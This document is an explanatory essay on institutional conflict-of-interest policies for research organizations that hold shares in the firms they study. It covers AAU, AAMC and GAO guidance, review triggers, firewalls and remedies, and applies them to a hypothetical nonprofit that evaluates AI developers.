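# Institutional conflict-of-interest policies for organizations that hold shares in the firms they study

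## How an organization's own shareholdings can conflict with its research

An institutional conflict of interest exists when the financial interests of an organization, or of officials acting for it, might affect or reasonably appear to affect its research. The standard example is a university that owns part of a drug company and also runs a trial of that company's drug. The university's stake gains or loses value depending on the trial's result. The same conflict can arise in any organization that studies the products, conduct or risks of a company it partly owns (a "studied firm"), even if that company isn't paying for the research.

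Suppose a research institute has an endowment (long-term investments that support its work) of $100 million, with $5 million of it in one firm's shares, and its staff find a serious fault in that firm's main product. If publishing the finding lowers the share price by a fifth, the institute loses $1 million. The holding is a problem even if nobody suppresses anything. The people who choose topics, approve budgets and decide when a paper is ready may know about it and could be influenced by it, and readers who learn of it later will wonder whether it affected the research.

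The main guidance comes from two American associations. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which had 62 leading research universities as members in 2008 according to Inside Higher Ed, published its *Report on Individual and Institutional Financial Conflict of Interest* in October 2001. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, followed in October 2002 with *Protecting Subjects, Preserving Trust, Promoting Progress II*, produced by its task force on financial conflicts in clinical research. In 2008 the two associations issued a joint report, *Protecting Patients, Preserving Integrity, Advancing Health*. All three reports are voluntary guidance. The second and third deal with research on human subjects, such as drug trials.

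### How a research organization comes to own shares

The simplest way for an organization to acquire shares in a firm it studies is to buy them. Endowments hold company shares as an ordinary long-term investment, and a large fund may own a little of a studied firm without any researcher knowing. The Association of American Universities (AAU) treated these holdings as the less urgent case because most universities already had a firewall, meaning rules and structures that assign investment decisions and research decisions to different people. But a university can also deliberately buy a large stake. *Biomedical Research* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, describes a case that came to light in the late 1980s. The president of a large university put the equivalent of one-fifth of its endowment into a biotechnology start-up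 that used the university's own technologies. The university came to hold more than 70 percent of the company, university officials sat on the company's board, and the company did research through the university. GAO concluded that decisions about research had become improperly mixed with decisions about the investment.

Licensing worried the AAU more. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities to keep the patents on inventions they had made with federal money, and to commercialize them. Universities produced about 250 patents a year before the Act and, by GAO's count, more than 4,800 in 1998. A professor reports an invention to the university's technology transfer office, which judges whether it could sell and who owns it, then looks for a company to license it and bear the costs. If no company will take the risk, the university may patent the invention itself and license it to a start-up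 in exchange for shares, since a new company might not have the $25,000 to $50,000 that patenting and licensing a product cost on average at the time. One of the five universities that GAO visited generally required a stake whenever an employee developed a technology on the job and then helped a business bring it to market.

Universities often hold the shares they receive for licensing their inventions outside the endowment. The Bayh-Dole Act requires them to spend the proceeds from federally funded inventions on research and education, after licensing expenses, and the Association of American Universities (AAU) noted that offices with research responsibilities sometimes manage the shares. The usual separation between investment management and research can therefore be missing for the shares whose value the university's own laboratories influence most.

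Donors can also give shares instead of cash, and the AAU lists gift funds alongside endowments as places where universities hold equity. Gifts can cause trouble even when they include no shares, since an institution that hopes for more of them could lose them. Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, recount the case of Nancy Olivieri, the lead investigator on a drug trial in Toronto, who tried to warn of major safety risks and lost her position. The drug's maker, Apotex, had been supporting a new medical centre at the University of Toronto. The AAMC task force advised institutions to consider the size of a sponsor's gifts, whether the money is for the department that would do the research, and whether an official with authority over the research helped solicit it.

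### Why the guidance appeared when it did

Universities owned shares long before anyone wrote rules about the conflicts this can create. After 1980, more university research had a company ready to turn it into a product. In *Conflicts of Interest in Human Subjects Research* (2003), David Korn and Susan Ehringhaus, who took part in the work of both associations, point to the Bayh-Dole Act, the shrinking gap between basic discovery and commercial product, the growth of a biotechnology industry around recombinant DNA, and a 1980 Supreme Court ruling that allowed patents on genetically engineered bacteria. Research funding also grew. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, rose from a little over $3 billion in 1980 to more than $20 billion in 2001, and GAO put drug companies' research funding at $1.5 billion in 1980 and $22.4 billion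 in 2000.

Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999 while taking part in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Haarmann and colleagues, the university, the scientist James Wilson and the commercial sponsor Biogen had financial ties through a company called Genovo. Genovo funded the university institute that financed the trial, and both Genovo and the university stood to gain if the trial succeeded. Nobody told participants about these interests during the consent process.

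The AAU set up its task force in March 2000, and the AAMC announced its own that October. According to Korn and Ehringhaus, the AAMC limited its task force to clinical research because it knew of the AAU's wider project. GAO's report came out in November 2001, a month after the AAU's, so it could influence only the later guidance. GAO found that federal rules covered the financial interests of individual researchers but not those of institutions. It recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services write guidance or regulations to fill the gap, and the department agreed.

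Regulation was therefore a real prospect, which gave universities a reason to act first. The AAU warned that if universities could not show accountability, "more prescriptive approaches may well be pursued" by government. University presidents, vice presidents and lawyers filled most of the seats on its task force. The AAMC's task force was more mixed, with patient advocates, journalists and executives from Genentech, Guidant and Wyeth-Ayerst, but it too had many members who were writing rules for their own employers. It described its recommendations as more expansive than the law or standard practice of the time, although such a process might be expected to produce soft rules.

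Universities did not have to follow the 2002 recommendations, and many did not. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) describes the 2008 joint report as partly a response to evidence that medical centers had not implemented them.

### The definitions of 2001 and 2002

Under the AAU's definition, a conflict may occur when a company has a "financial interest" in a professor's research and the university is also connected to that company, through an investment or some other relationship. The connection counts whether it belongs to the institution itself, a senior manager or trustee, a department or an affiliated foundation. The AAMC task force instead focused on effects, saying that an institution may have a conflict whenever its financial interests, or those of an official acting on its behalf, might affect or "reasonably appear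 to affect" how the institution conducts, reviews or oversees research on human subjects.

The AAU's and AAMC's tests overlap heavily but differ in some cases. The AAU's applies in any field of study, but it fits awkwardly where the company neither funds the research nor licenses anything from the university. A carmaker arguably has a "financial interest" in a crash study by people it has never met, since the results could reduce its sales, but the wording seems meant for sponsors and licensees. The AAMC's test depends only on whether the institution's holding might affect the work. It is limited to research on human subjects, but if it applied in every field, as the AAU's does, it would easily cover the crash study and suit any research organization.

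The words about appearance matter because bias inside an organization rarely leaves a trace. A study that nobody proposed, or a draft that went through an extra round of review, looks like ordinary academic life. If a conflict required proof of bias, hardly any institution would ever have one. The Institute of Medicine likewise treats a conflict as a risk of undue influence, and holds that conflict policies exist to prevent compromised decisions, whereas misconduct inquiries come after the damage. Outside readers can see the published paper and the shareholding but cannot check what happened in between, and even a sound study loses much of its use if they have good reason to doubt it.

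*AAMC policy on institutional COI* (2008), a blog post from March of that year, criticized the 2008 model policy, whose definition is very similar to the 2002 report's. The post called that definition "impossibly broad" and doubted that any institutional activity would fall outside it. It also objected that the wording misses the ethical point, a conflict between money and the institution's duty to protect research integrity and human subjects. The second objection is weaker against the 2002 report, which names those duties immediately after its definition. The first seems right as far as it goes, since every university has a financial interest in its next grant and only the word "reasonably" excludes such interests. The breadth does less harm than it might because the definition is only the first step. Thresholds then determine which holdings need review, and the presumption against doing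 the research applies to those same holdings.

### What the institution owns and what its officials own

Both reports use the same term for two different situations. In one, the institution itself owns the shares or is due royalties from the product under study. In the other, the shares belong to an official, such as a president, trustee, dean or sometimes the head of a laboratory.

The official's case resembles an individual conflict of interest, which arises from one researcher's personal finances, but an official's decisions can affect more of the institution's research. The AAU defines an individual conflict as a situation in which financial considerations may compromise, or appear to compromise, an investigator's professional judgment in conducting or reporting research. Such a conflict can distort the choice of statistical methods, the hiring of staff or the sharing of results. A professor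 with shares in a device maker can skew their own study, but a dean with the same shares can steer appointments, promotions and laboratory space toward work that helps the company, an example the Institute of Medicine uses, and does so in the institution's name. The AAMC task force treats an official's holding as an institutional matter when the official's authority is so pervasive, or responsibility for research so direct, that the official's interests are hard to separate from the institution's. Officials without such authority stay under the rules for individuals.

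One project can involve both individual and institutional conflicts of interest. A university and its professor may both hold shares in a start-up that has licensed the professor's invention and wants the professor to test it. The AAU wanted institutions to address both interests and reach consistent decisions. If the review of the professor's shares stops the project, the university doesn't have to consider its own shares.

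Conflict-of-interest rules covered individual researchers before they covered institutions. US federal regulations of 1995 required researchers with federal grants to report significant financial interests to their institutions, which had to deal with any conflict they found. According to the Institute of Medicine, the regulators deliberately left out institutional conflicts. In 2000, Marcia Angell asked how academic medical centers could justify strict policies for their researchers "when their own ties are so extensive", a remark quoted in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Human Subjects Research* (2002). *Conflicted and confused?*, a review of policies at 24 leading British universities, found that these policies also invariably concentrated on the relationships of individuals.

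### Why replacing the researcher does not help

Recusal, which means removing a person with an interest from a decision or project, is a good remedy for an individual conflict. If one scientist owns shares in the studied firm, a colleague without shares can run the study. Recusal can also work for an official, but the AAMC task force cautioned that a research dean who has to step back from most research decisions can no longer do the job and may have to sell the shares or resign.

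When the employer owns the shares, replacing the scientist does not remove the conflict, because the replacement works for the same owner. The head of department who decides on promotion, the lawyers who read the draft, and usually most members of the institutional review board, the ethics committee that must approve research on people, work for that owner too. According to the AAMC task force, the problem is that the conflicted institution employs the people who review, supervise and conduct the research. An interviewee in *Members of the Same Club*, a study of American ethics boards, described a similar problem in a case that did not involve shares. Faculty members wanted to find out whether a university's lower-paid employees had the same access to health care as its higher-paid ones. The administration refused, citing the confidentiality of health records, and would have refused a different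 lead researcher too. The interviewee suspected that the university feared what the study would find.

Referring a decision to more senior staff does not remove the conflict. The Institute of Medicine concluded that nobody who makes decisions inside an institution is fully free of its conflicts, since even a chief executive's reputation and tenure may depend on the institution's finances.

Returns on an institution's shares help pay for laboratories, teaching and patient care, so an official who protects their value can sincerely believe that this serves the institution's mission. Because that belief is often correct, the institution may never carefully review serious conflicts.

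One counterargument is that researchers cannot favor their employer's holdings if they do not know what it owns. At four of the five universities that GAO visited, officials said that most investigators were unaware of the institution's investments. Haarmann and colleagues adopt a definition that counts only the institutional interests of which the individual is aware. Researchers' ignorance offers less protection under the AAMC's definition, because the senior officials who oversee both money and research still know what the institution owns, and an outsider cannot verify who else does.

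No one knows how often institutional shareholdings bias research. Haarmann and colleagues found 48 publications on institutional conflicts in health research, and most of the empirical ones described single cases. The argument for safeguards rests on those cases and on the incentives, which are clear.

Those incentives can also arise outside medicine. A nonprofit that assesses companies building frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, may buy their shares for its endowment or receive them from a donor. A critical assessment could then reduce the value of the nonprofit's assets, even if the company paid nothing for the work and no human subjects took part.

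## When a shareholding calls for review, and when the research should not go ahead

The AAMC task force defined institutional conflicts of interest broadly, so it listed the particular interests that always call for a formal inquiry. For those interests, it also recommended a rebuttable presumption that the institution should not do the research unless a committee finds compelling reasons to allow it.

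### The four triggers

The AAMC task force asked institutions to open an inquiry whenever at least one of these conditions holds:

- The institution has a right to royalties from sales of the product that the research is testing.
- Through technology licensing, or investments related to it, the institution has obtained equity of any value in an unlisted company that sponsors human-subjects research at the institution.
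- By the same route, the institution has obtained equity worth more than $100,000 in a publicly traded company that sponsors such research there.
- An official with direct responsibility for human-subjects research has a significant financial interest in the sponsor or in the product.

Equity here includes options and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. A sponsor is a company that commissions a study, usually by paying for it.

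The $100,000 threshold is the value above which an institution must report or review a holding. Institutions use current market prices, so a rise in the share price alone can push a stake over the threshold. The task force gave no calculation for the figure. It asked the AAMC to reassess the amount periodically and noted that a stake in a subsidiary that sponsors research might need review at a lower value. Federal rules for individual researchers at the time set thresholds of $10,000 of equity or 5 percent ownership, according to the AAU.

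The task force counted five kinds of interest as significant for officials. Equity in an unlisted sponsor counts at any value. Equity in a listed sponsor counts above the small exempt amount in the AAMC's 2001 guidelines for individuals, with an exception for certain mutual funds. Consulting fees, honoraria and gifts count if their total has exceeded the exempt amount or will probably exceed it within the next twelve months. Serving the sponsor as an officer or board member counts even if the post is unpaid. A seat on the sponsor's scientific advisory board also counts, unless the official has no significant interest in the sponsor or product and agrees not to acquire one until at least three years after the research ends.

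These triggers apply even where an institution has completely separated its research from its investments. The task force thought that this separation generally prevents institutional conflicts, but that these particular interests could still affect research or appear to.

A shareholding can trigger a review only if somebody reports it. The task force wanted the technology licensing office to notify the reviewers when the university takes, or plans to take, shares or royalties from a possible sponsor. It also wanted officials who oversee research on people to report their own interests every year. The 2002 report does not similarly require the endowment's managers to report what they buy.

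### Three holdings outside the triggers

Both equity triggers apply only when the shares come from technology licensing or related investments and the company sponsors human-subjects research at the institution. These limits suit a university with a patent office and a hospital, but they leave out holdings that clearly fit the task force's own definition of a conflict.

Suppose a university's endowment buys $20 million of shares in a listed drug company on the open market, and the company then pays for a trial at the university's hospital. The trigger does not apply, even though the holding is 200 times the threshold and the company is a sponsor, because the shares have nothing to do with licensing. This fits the task force's view that a firewall normally separates such holdings from research decisions. The trigger would apply if the university had bought the shares to enlarge a stake it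 first received for a license, since the purchase would then be an investment related to licensing.

Suppose an engineer at a company gives a research institute $2 million of the company's shares. Neither equity trigger applies, because the institute did not obtain the shares through licensing. The task force's separate advice on gifts doesn't apply either, because it covers gifts from potential commercial sponsors and the engineer is a private person. A fall in the share price would still cost the institute as much as if the company had donated the shares. The relationship with the donor is different, since an engineer cannot promise further gifts on the employer's behalf. But if many employees of one company give to the same institute, it may come to depend on them as a group, and may expect them to dislike criticism of their employer.

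The equity triggers apply only to shares in a study's sponsor, so they miss shares in a firm whose product is studied with other funding. Suppose a university received shares in a start-up in exchange for a license, the stake is now worth $5 million, and a professor uses a government grant to test the start-up's product on volunteers. Neither equity trigger would require a review. If the university held royalty rights in the product instead, it would have to review the study, because the royalty trigger depends on the product being tested, regardless of who funds the study. The wording for officials is unclear. It mentions interests in the sponsor or the product, but all five kinds of significant interest concern a sponsor, so it may or may not cover a dean who owns shares in a manufacturer that is not a sponsor.

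The AAMC task force called its report an initial response and told institutions to judge relationships outside its list for themselves. However, an institution that copied only the triggers into its rules would not have to review any of the three holdings above. A nonprofit that licenses no technology would never meet either equity trigger, whatever shares it owned.

Washington University's policy (2009) closes part of this gap. For research of every kind, it calls for review of equity in sponsors and in companies that make or distribute a product under study at the university. It also requires review if licensing or related investments have given the university the right to appoint a director to such a company's board. For gifts and officials' interests, the policy also covers these companies' known business competitors, which is sensible because a damaging study of one product can make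 money for the owner of a rival.

This wording still leaves two of the gaps. The equity provisions apply only to shares from licensing and related investments, so they don't cover ordinary endowment purchases. The policy also refers to products that researchers study or test, but a report on a company's lobbying, staffing or internal safety rules may not involve a product.

### Large gifts and shares that are hard to sell

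The AAMC task force put gifts on a separate list of relationships that may need scrutiny, depending on the circumstances. It asks, among other things, whether a gift is so large that it might affect the oversight of research, or appear to, even when the institution holds it in the general endowment. Putting a gift there usually weakens its influence, because the income supports the whole institution and no laboratory depends on it. This doesn't work if the gift makes up a large part of the endowment, because every department's budget then depends on it.

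The gift test has no dollar figure, so it is harder to apply than a $100,000 threshold, but it suits institutions of different sizes better. A $5 million gift adds 0.05 percent to a $10 billion endowment and 50 percent to a $10 million one. The same reasoning applies to shares from any source, because the institution's potential loss depends on the size of its holding and its other assets, not on who gave the shares.

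The task force asked institutions to adopt clear gift policies, report gifts to the development office, which raises funds, and manage any conflict through disclosure or other means. It did not want to stop companies from giving. Washington University went further by requiring formal review of significant gifts. Its policy counts discounts, fellowships and unrestricted educational grants as gifts, along with gifts from foundations that a company set up or is closely affiliated with. Another factor is whether an official with authority over the research helped solicit the gift or manage it after it arrived. The policy's wording still does not cover a private employee's donation.

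The AAU also advised review groups to be warier of shares that are harder to sell, because the university's own research can affect their value much more. For example, a start-up that grew out of a university laboratory may have one product, and the university may run the main trial of it. A bad result could make the start-up's shares worthless, while the same result would hardly affect a large listed company with fifty products.

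Illiquidity also makes the conflict harder to end. A university can sell listed shares within days, but it may have to keep a start-up's shares until the start-up lists on an exchange or another company buys it. Contracts may restrict sales in the meantime. The value of the shares is uncertain because no market sets a daily price. This uncertainty is a good reason for the AAMC's decision to review unlisted equity of any value.

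The AAU's reason is weaker for a very large unlisted company, because its value depends on many products and customers and is unlikely to fall far because of one university's study. But the shares are still hard to sell, and their price is still uncertain.

### A worked example

A hypothetical nonprofit that studies AI developers spends $10 million a year. It holds $30 million of shares in one developer, enough to pay for three years of work, and is about to publish a report on the safety of that developer's newest model. The table shows how much the nonprofit would gain or lose if the report moved the share price, both with this holding and with one of $100,000.

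| Value of the holding | Price moves by 2% | Price moves by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $600,000 (6% of the annual budget) | $6 million (60% of the annual budget) |
| $100,000 | $2,000 (0.02% of the annual budget) | $20,000 (0.2% of the annual budget) |

If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, a 2 percent fall in the $30 million holding equals the annual cost of four researchers. A 20 percent fall might force the nonprofit to close programs. Losing the entire $100,000 holding would cost only 1 percent of one year's budget, the same amount as a price change of a third of a percent in the larger holding.

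One nonprofit's report will rarely move a large company's value by 20 percent. If the chance of a fall that large is one in a hundred, the expected loss from it is $60,000, and a sensible director would not risk the organization's reputation to avoid that loss. The chance is higher if the report could lead a regulator to act or a major customer to leave. The nonprofit also faces this risk with every report on the developer, so it can influence which topics the nonprofit chooses over several years. The possible gains matter as much as the losses, since a report that reassures investors could make the nonprofit richer.

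A minimum of $100,000 works well for a nonprofit of this size, because holdings below it are too small to matter much. But it doesn't distinguish a $200,000 holding from a $30 million one, which could decide whether the organization survives. A fixed sum also doesn't account for the owner's size. A university with a $10 billion endowment would hardly notice losing $1 million, but the same loss would equal a tenth of this nonprofit's annual budget. A threshold set as a share of annual spending would adjust for this difference.

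### How the presumption works

Once a trigger applies, the institution can avoid the rest of the procedure by removing the interest. The AAMC task force did not require committee review if recusal had resolved an official's conflict or if the institution had eliminated the conflict another way, such as by selling the shares.

If the interest remains, the committee examines the facts of the case. It starts from the position that the research should not take place at the institution or under its auspices, so it refuses permission if the arguments are evenly balanced. The research can go ahead only if those who want it show that the circumstances are compelling and the committee approves an effective plan for managing the conflict.

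The task force did not define "compelling", but it listed what the committee should consider:

- the nature of the science and of the financial interest
- how closely the interest is related to the research
- how much the research could affect the interest
- how much risk the research poses to human subjects
- whether the institution is uniquely qualified to do the work, for example because it has special equipment, a rare group of patients or investigators with unusual experience

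The task force wanted institutions, whenever possible, to avoid conflicts that involve significant risk to subjects, even if nobody else could do the research as well.

Suppose a university owns shares in an unlisted start-up that makes a heart implant its surgeons invented. The start-up wants to sponsor the first small trial at the university's hospital. The shares trigger the presumption against the research, whatever they are worth. The university can argue that only its surgeons know how to place the implant safely. The task force gave a similar example of compelling circumstances, an early-stage or feasibility trial that needs the institution's own experts. The committee might let the hospital run the trial with outside monitors and a second ethics review by a board elsewhere.

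A few years later, the start-up plans a large trial at twenty hospitals. Other surgeons have learned the procedure by then, so the argument from special expertise is much weaker. Under the task force's rules for multi-site trials, the university could take part as one of the hospitals, but it should not be the primary site or coordinate the trial while it holds the shares.

The AAU recommended a more flexible approach for research that does not involve people. Its rule was to always disclose the conflict, manage it in most cases, and prohibit the activity when necessary. A review group weighs the likely benefits of doing the research at that university against the risks, without presuming either answer. If the benefits are large and the risks low, stopping the research could deprive the public of something valuable. If the scientific advantages are speculative and the risks great, the university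 should refuse. For research on people, the AAU asked for the same special scrutiny it applied to individual researchers, whose related financial interests it generally would not allow.

The difference between these approaches may be smaller in practice than it appears. Washington University uses both. It starts from a presumption against combining research on people with a financial interest, and it reviews other research case by case. Its committee considers the same seven factors in both, including how closely the interest relates to the research and how well the university could manage the conflict. For research on people, the committee also considers the risk to participants and the university's unique qualifications. A committee that wanted to approve a project could probably find reasons under either procedure. The presumption mainly changes who has to make the argument, though under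 the university's policy the committee should also document the compelling circumstances in its report.

### Who sits on the conflict committee

The conflict committee is a standing group that reviews an institution's financial interests and recommends how to handle them. The AAMC task force wanted members with enough seniority, expertise and independence to make recommendations that people would take seriously. No member should be in the direct line of authority over human-subjects research. A committee might include trustees, senior faculty and people with no professional, personal or financial ties to the institution. Members with a conflict in a case must step aside for alternates.

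The task force strongly urged institutions to appoint at least one outside member, because this would make the committee's deliberations more transparent and its conclusions more credible. An outsider can also vote more freely than an employee to stop a profitable project that the president or dean wanted, because the outsider does not depend on either of them for promotion, salary or laboratory space. One outsider among eight insiders will lose any vote the insiders agree on, but can still ask awkward questions and object on the record.

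Many universities already had a committee for individual conflicts. The task force allowed them to use it for institutional cases too, but encouraged them to consider a separate committee, partly because these cases are complex and sensitive and need senior people. A committee used to reviewing a professor's consulting fees may find it much harder to question the president's plans for a university company.

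The AAU left universities more choice. Their review group could combine senior officers, the university's lawyer, faculty and possibly members of the public. It could instead be made up of governing board members, as many universities do for audits, or of senior officers who report to the president. Officials from other universities could also take part. These options offer very different protection. Senior officers who report to the president are poorly placed to judge an investment the president favors. Officials from another university have less to fear, but they may still be lenient if they expect the same treatment in return.

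Washington University normally appoints six to nine committee members for staggered four-year terms. At least one should have no affiliation with the university, and two should be senior faculty, one from each of its main campuses. More than half of the voting members must attend for a meeting to be valid, including at least one trustee or unaffiliated member. The committee can therefore meet without an unaffiliated member if a trustee attends. The chancellor or a designee appoints the members, and the chancellor and the board of trustees make the final decision on what the university does about a conflict.

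That arrangement is hard to avoid entirely, since somebody has to be legally responsible for the institution. But it means a conflict committee can only advise the people who may have wanted the investment. Requiring the committee to send its written conclusions to the chancellor and the chair of the trustees' audit committee helps somewhat, because it leaves a record if they overrule it.

### The four remedies

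The AAU gave review groups four options when a university's investment conflicts with its research. A group can recommend that the university stop the research or not begin it, reduce or change its financial stake, separate financial and research decisions more strictly, or have the work closely monitored. It can also combine these, for example by recommending that the university sell half of its shares and bring in outside monitors.

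Stopping the research prevents the conflict from affecting the results, but the institution and the public lose whatever the study would have found. Reducing the stake deals with the cause of the conflict and lets the research continue, but how much it helps depends on how much the institution sells. If the nonprofit in the worked example sold half of its shares, it would still have $15 million in the developer, and a 20 percent fall would cost it $3 million, or 30 percent of its annual budget. It would have to sell more than 99 percent of the shares to reduce its stake to $100,000. An institution with illiquid shares may be unable to sell any, so the AAU's advice to be wary of them matters most before the institution accepts them.

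Stricter separation and monitoring both leave the holding in place. Separation tries to keep the people who make research decisions away from the holding, while monitoring has someone check the work. Washington University lists several forms of monitoring, including an outside ethics board, outside checks on how researchers judge a trial's main outcomes, and an outside safety board that reviews the study's design and the reporting of its results. If the conflict comes from an official, the university can also appoint a "safe haven", a senior person without a conflict to whom the researcher can take concerns.

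Monitors can check a study's data and conclusions, but they can't easily detect when nobody proposed a study because everyone knew it would be unwelcome. Monitoring therefore suits a clinical trial, which has a written protocol and measurable outcomes, better than an organization that chooses its own topics. Reducing the stake works in both settings because it weakens the incentive to avoid a topic or soften a conclusion.

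### Whether the presumption should extend to research on companies

The AAMC's presumption applies only to research on human subjects. A report on a company's products or conduct usually puts no volunteers at risk, so the case for extending the presumption to such reports depends on how much the original argument relies on the risk to volunteers.

The argument's premise is that the institution owns something whose value the research could change. This is equally true when an organization reports on a company whose shares it holds, and the worked example suggests that a small organization may have far more at stake, relative to its budget, than a university does.

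Another premise of the argument is that people inside the institution cannot reliably control the conflict, because they work for the owner of the shares. This premise does not depend on the research involving human subjects either. A small nonprofit may be in a worse position than a university, which has many separate departments and tenured professors it cannot easily dismiss. In a nonprofit with forty employees, the director who raises the money may also approve every report.

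Human subjects matter most at the next step. A biased decision in a trial can injure or kill a person who trusted the institution, and the AAU justified its stricter rule by saying research on humans "creates risks that non-human research does not". Research on companies has no such participants, but people rely on its findings. If an organization plays down a dangerous fault in a product, customers may keep using the product and regulators may not act. This could harm more people than a biased decision in a trial. The harm is less direct, though, because readers have to believe the report and act on it, and they may have other sources.

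Harm to a volunteer is also often permanent, so a safeguard has to work before the trial starts. Other researchers can sometimes correct a misleading report on a company before it does much damage, but only if they have the same evidence. If the company gave one organization confidential access to its products, nobody else may be able to check the findings. Outsiders also can't correct findings that the organization never publishes.

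Finally, the presumption relies on the idea that not doing the research is the safe choice. This is usually right for a trial, since an experiment that never happens cannot hurt volunteers, and the sponsor can often go to another hospital. It is much less convincing for research on a company whose products are already on sale. If the organization cancels its study, people keep buying the products and any faults remain unknown. Few other organizations may have the skill, money and willingness to do the work. Cancellation also protects the value of the shares, which is what a conflicted owner would want. A company's employees could even end an organization's scrutiny of their employer by giving the organization enough shares.

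Supporters of extension can point out that the AAMC task force was worried about the objectivity of research and the loss of public support as well as physical risk, and those first two concerns apply in any field. The task force left research in general to the AAU, so we can infer little from its narrow scope about whether its members would have opposed a wider presumption. The 2008 joint report urges institutions to apply its principles to all research. Even the AAU thought that universities in any field should avoid some arrangements rather than manage them, such as accepting shares in a company when the two expect to continue doing research together.

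Opponents can reply that a general presumption would block much harmless work. A university may own shares in a battery company while its chemists study one of the company's materials, and the worst likely outcome is a flawed paper that other chemists correct. The AAU thought the problem was rarely the conflict itself and more often a failure to disclose, assess or manage it. In a later letter to the National Institutes of Health, the AAU and the AAMC supported managing conflicts "commensurate with the level of risk involved". Under this principle, the battery study would need lighter rules, but a report that governments use to decide whether a powerful product is safe would need strict ones, even though it has no human subjects.

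Washington University (WashU) mostly follows the opponents' side in practice. Its policy is meant to protect participants from harm and to protect the integrity of research, and WashU's *Research Conflicts of Interest* (2024) still lists both purposes. The presumption applies only to research on people, but other research can still reach the committee. WashU's *Institutional Conflict of Interest Committee* gives the example of a junior faculty member who leads a project while working under an official with a conflict, if simple measures such as disclosure and a safe haven would not be enough. The university takes this risk to the researcher's independence seriously even when no human subjects are in danger.

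The strongest objection to extension applies to stopping the research but not to selling the shares. Washington University's presumption for research on people includes both options. By default, the university or official gives up the financial interest, or the research does not take place there. An organization that exists to study companies could adopt only the first option and presume that it should not keep a significant holding in a firm it studies. The research would go ahead, and the organization would need compelling reasons to keep the shares.

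## Separating investment decisions from research decisions

An organization that keeps shares in a firm it studies can still put different people in charge of its investments and its research, so that nobody responsible for the value of the shares has a say in what the researchers publish. The AAU made this separation a key goal for university holdings and thought much of the challenge was achieving a high degree of it.

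### The conditions for a firewall

In the AAU's description, a firewall exists when an institution's shares meet three conditions:

- The shares belong to the general endowment or investment portfolio.
- The institution manages them under its standard investment policy, with no special restrictions or considerations.
- The committee that oversees them, such as the trustees' finance and investment committee, has no control over the institution's programs and operations.

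The first condition keeps any single laboratory from depending on one company's shares. Under the standard policy, managers may buy, keep or sell shares only for financial reasons, so nobody keeps a stake to please a research partner. A committee without power over research programs can't cancel a study that could lower the portfolio's value.

Shares can meet some of these conditions and fail another. Suppose an engineer gives an institute shares in their employer on condition that the institute keeps them for ten years. The institute may put the shares in its general endowment under an independent committee, but the promise to keep them is a special restriction. The endowment's managers could not sell them during that time, even if the company became the main subject of the institute's research.

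Shares in start-ups often don't meet these conditions, because universities may hold them outside the endowment, in an office with research duties. The AAU therefore considered endowment firewalls "of less immediate concern" than new policies for start-up shares and royalties, though it still called the firewalls vital and said they needed careful design. In its checklist for campus leaders, the AAU also asks whether the university has rules on research sponsored by companies that the endowment has invested in.

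A nonprofit that has just received its first large block of shares has no long-standing firewall to rely on, as most universities did.

In 1980, a professor offered Harvard stock in a company based on Harvard research, and Derek Bok, then the university's president, refused it. Harvard Law School's *Institutional Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Universities* (2013) describes a symposium at which Bok explained why. Harvard already had rules to limit secrecy and the time professors spent on outside work. Bok worried more that the university would decide the promotion, salary and office space of someone whose company it partly owned. Even if administrators decided fairly, colleagues might suspect that money had played a part. An endowment firewall would have done little about this, because the administrators would have known about the shares.

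### Who may not hold both roles

Under the AAMC task force's rule, anyone with immediate authority over research on human subjects, such as a dean, a department chair, the head of a laboratory or the chair of an ethics board, should have no responsibility for managing the institution's investments or its technology transfer program. The task force wanted this separation to exist "in practice", so separate offices on an organization chart are not enough if one dean informally runs both.

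The task force used "management" to mean day-to-day decisions about individual securities and funds. It expected the governing board to continue overseeing the choice of investment managers and evaluating their performance. A trustee can therefore both help choose the endowment's manager and vote on the research budget without breaking the rule. The task force thought separation was harder to achieve when an institution managed its investments internally than when it used legally separate organizations.

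In a footnote, the task force conceded that the two sets of responsibilities "will necessarily converge" at some senior level, whether president, vice president or provost. In a passage of the 2008 joint report quoted by Inside Higher Ed, the associations also wrote that "the two streams of finance and research oversight inevitably converge". They asked for systems in the office of the president or another senior official to ensure that the safety of subjects and the integrity of data remained the top priority.

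This remedy is weak because it relies on the office of the president, who holds both responsibilities. The president's staff can remind the president of the university's duties but cannot overrule a decision. *AAMC policy on institutional COI* described a similar problem with conflict committees. It gave the hypothetical example of a president who sells the department of orthopedic surgery to a maker of artificial knees, and suggested that a committee with only two outsiders among its seven members would be unlikely to stand up to the president and trustees.

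The blog post suggested sending some of these cases to a committee at another university, which would send its own cases to a third, so that no two universities judged each other. The reviewers would not depend on the first university's president for their jobs. However, they would need to see the investments and research plans of a university that competes with their own for grants.

*Institutional Conflicts of Interest in Academic Research* (Resnik, 2015) proposed a committee of trustees and other independent experts, or one that reports directly to the board. Most trustees don't work for the university, and the board has final authority over it. But the board is also responsible for the university's finances, so it still oversees both investment and research decisions. Trustees may also have their own conflicts. Resnik cites a study that found that a quarter of private colleges and universities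 had financial ties to companies affiliated with their trustees.

### What GAO found at five universities

GAO visited five universities in 2001: Yale, Washington University in St. Louis, the University of Washington, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and the University of California, Los Angeles. It chose them from the 20 institutions that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, and all five did a lot of patenting and licensing. GAO warned that its findings might not apply elsewhere.

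All five universities separated the management of their main investments from their academic affairs. Professional investment managers, who were employees or contractors, made the daily investment decisions and reported to an investment committee or directly to the board. The boards generally had separate committees for investment and academic affairs, and the universities generally did not invest endowment money in start-ups connected with them. One official told GAO that this separation largely prevented financial and academic decisions from influencing each other. GAO did not test this claim, for example by comparing how the university treated research on companies in which it held shares with how it treated research on other companies.

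The universities separated start-up shares from research less thoroughly. Two placed the technology transfer office under the provost or vice provost, apart from the research office. The other three placed it under the official in charge of research, and one of these argued that closer communication would help prevent conflicts. The argument has some merit, since people who never talk may not notice that one office is negotiating for shares in a company whose product another office is testing. But the arrangement also puts one official in charge of both activities, which the AAMC task force advised against a year later.

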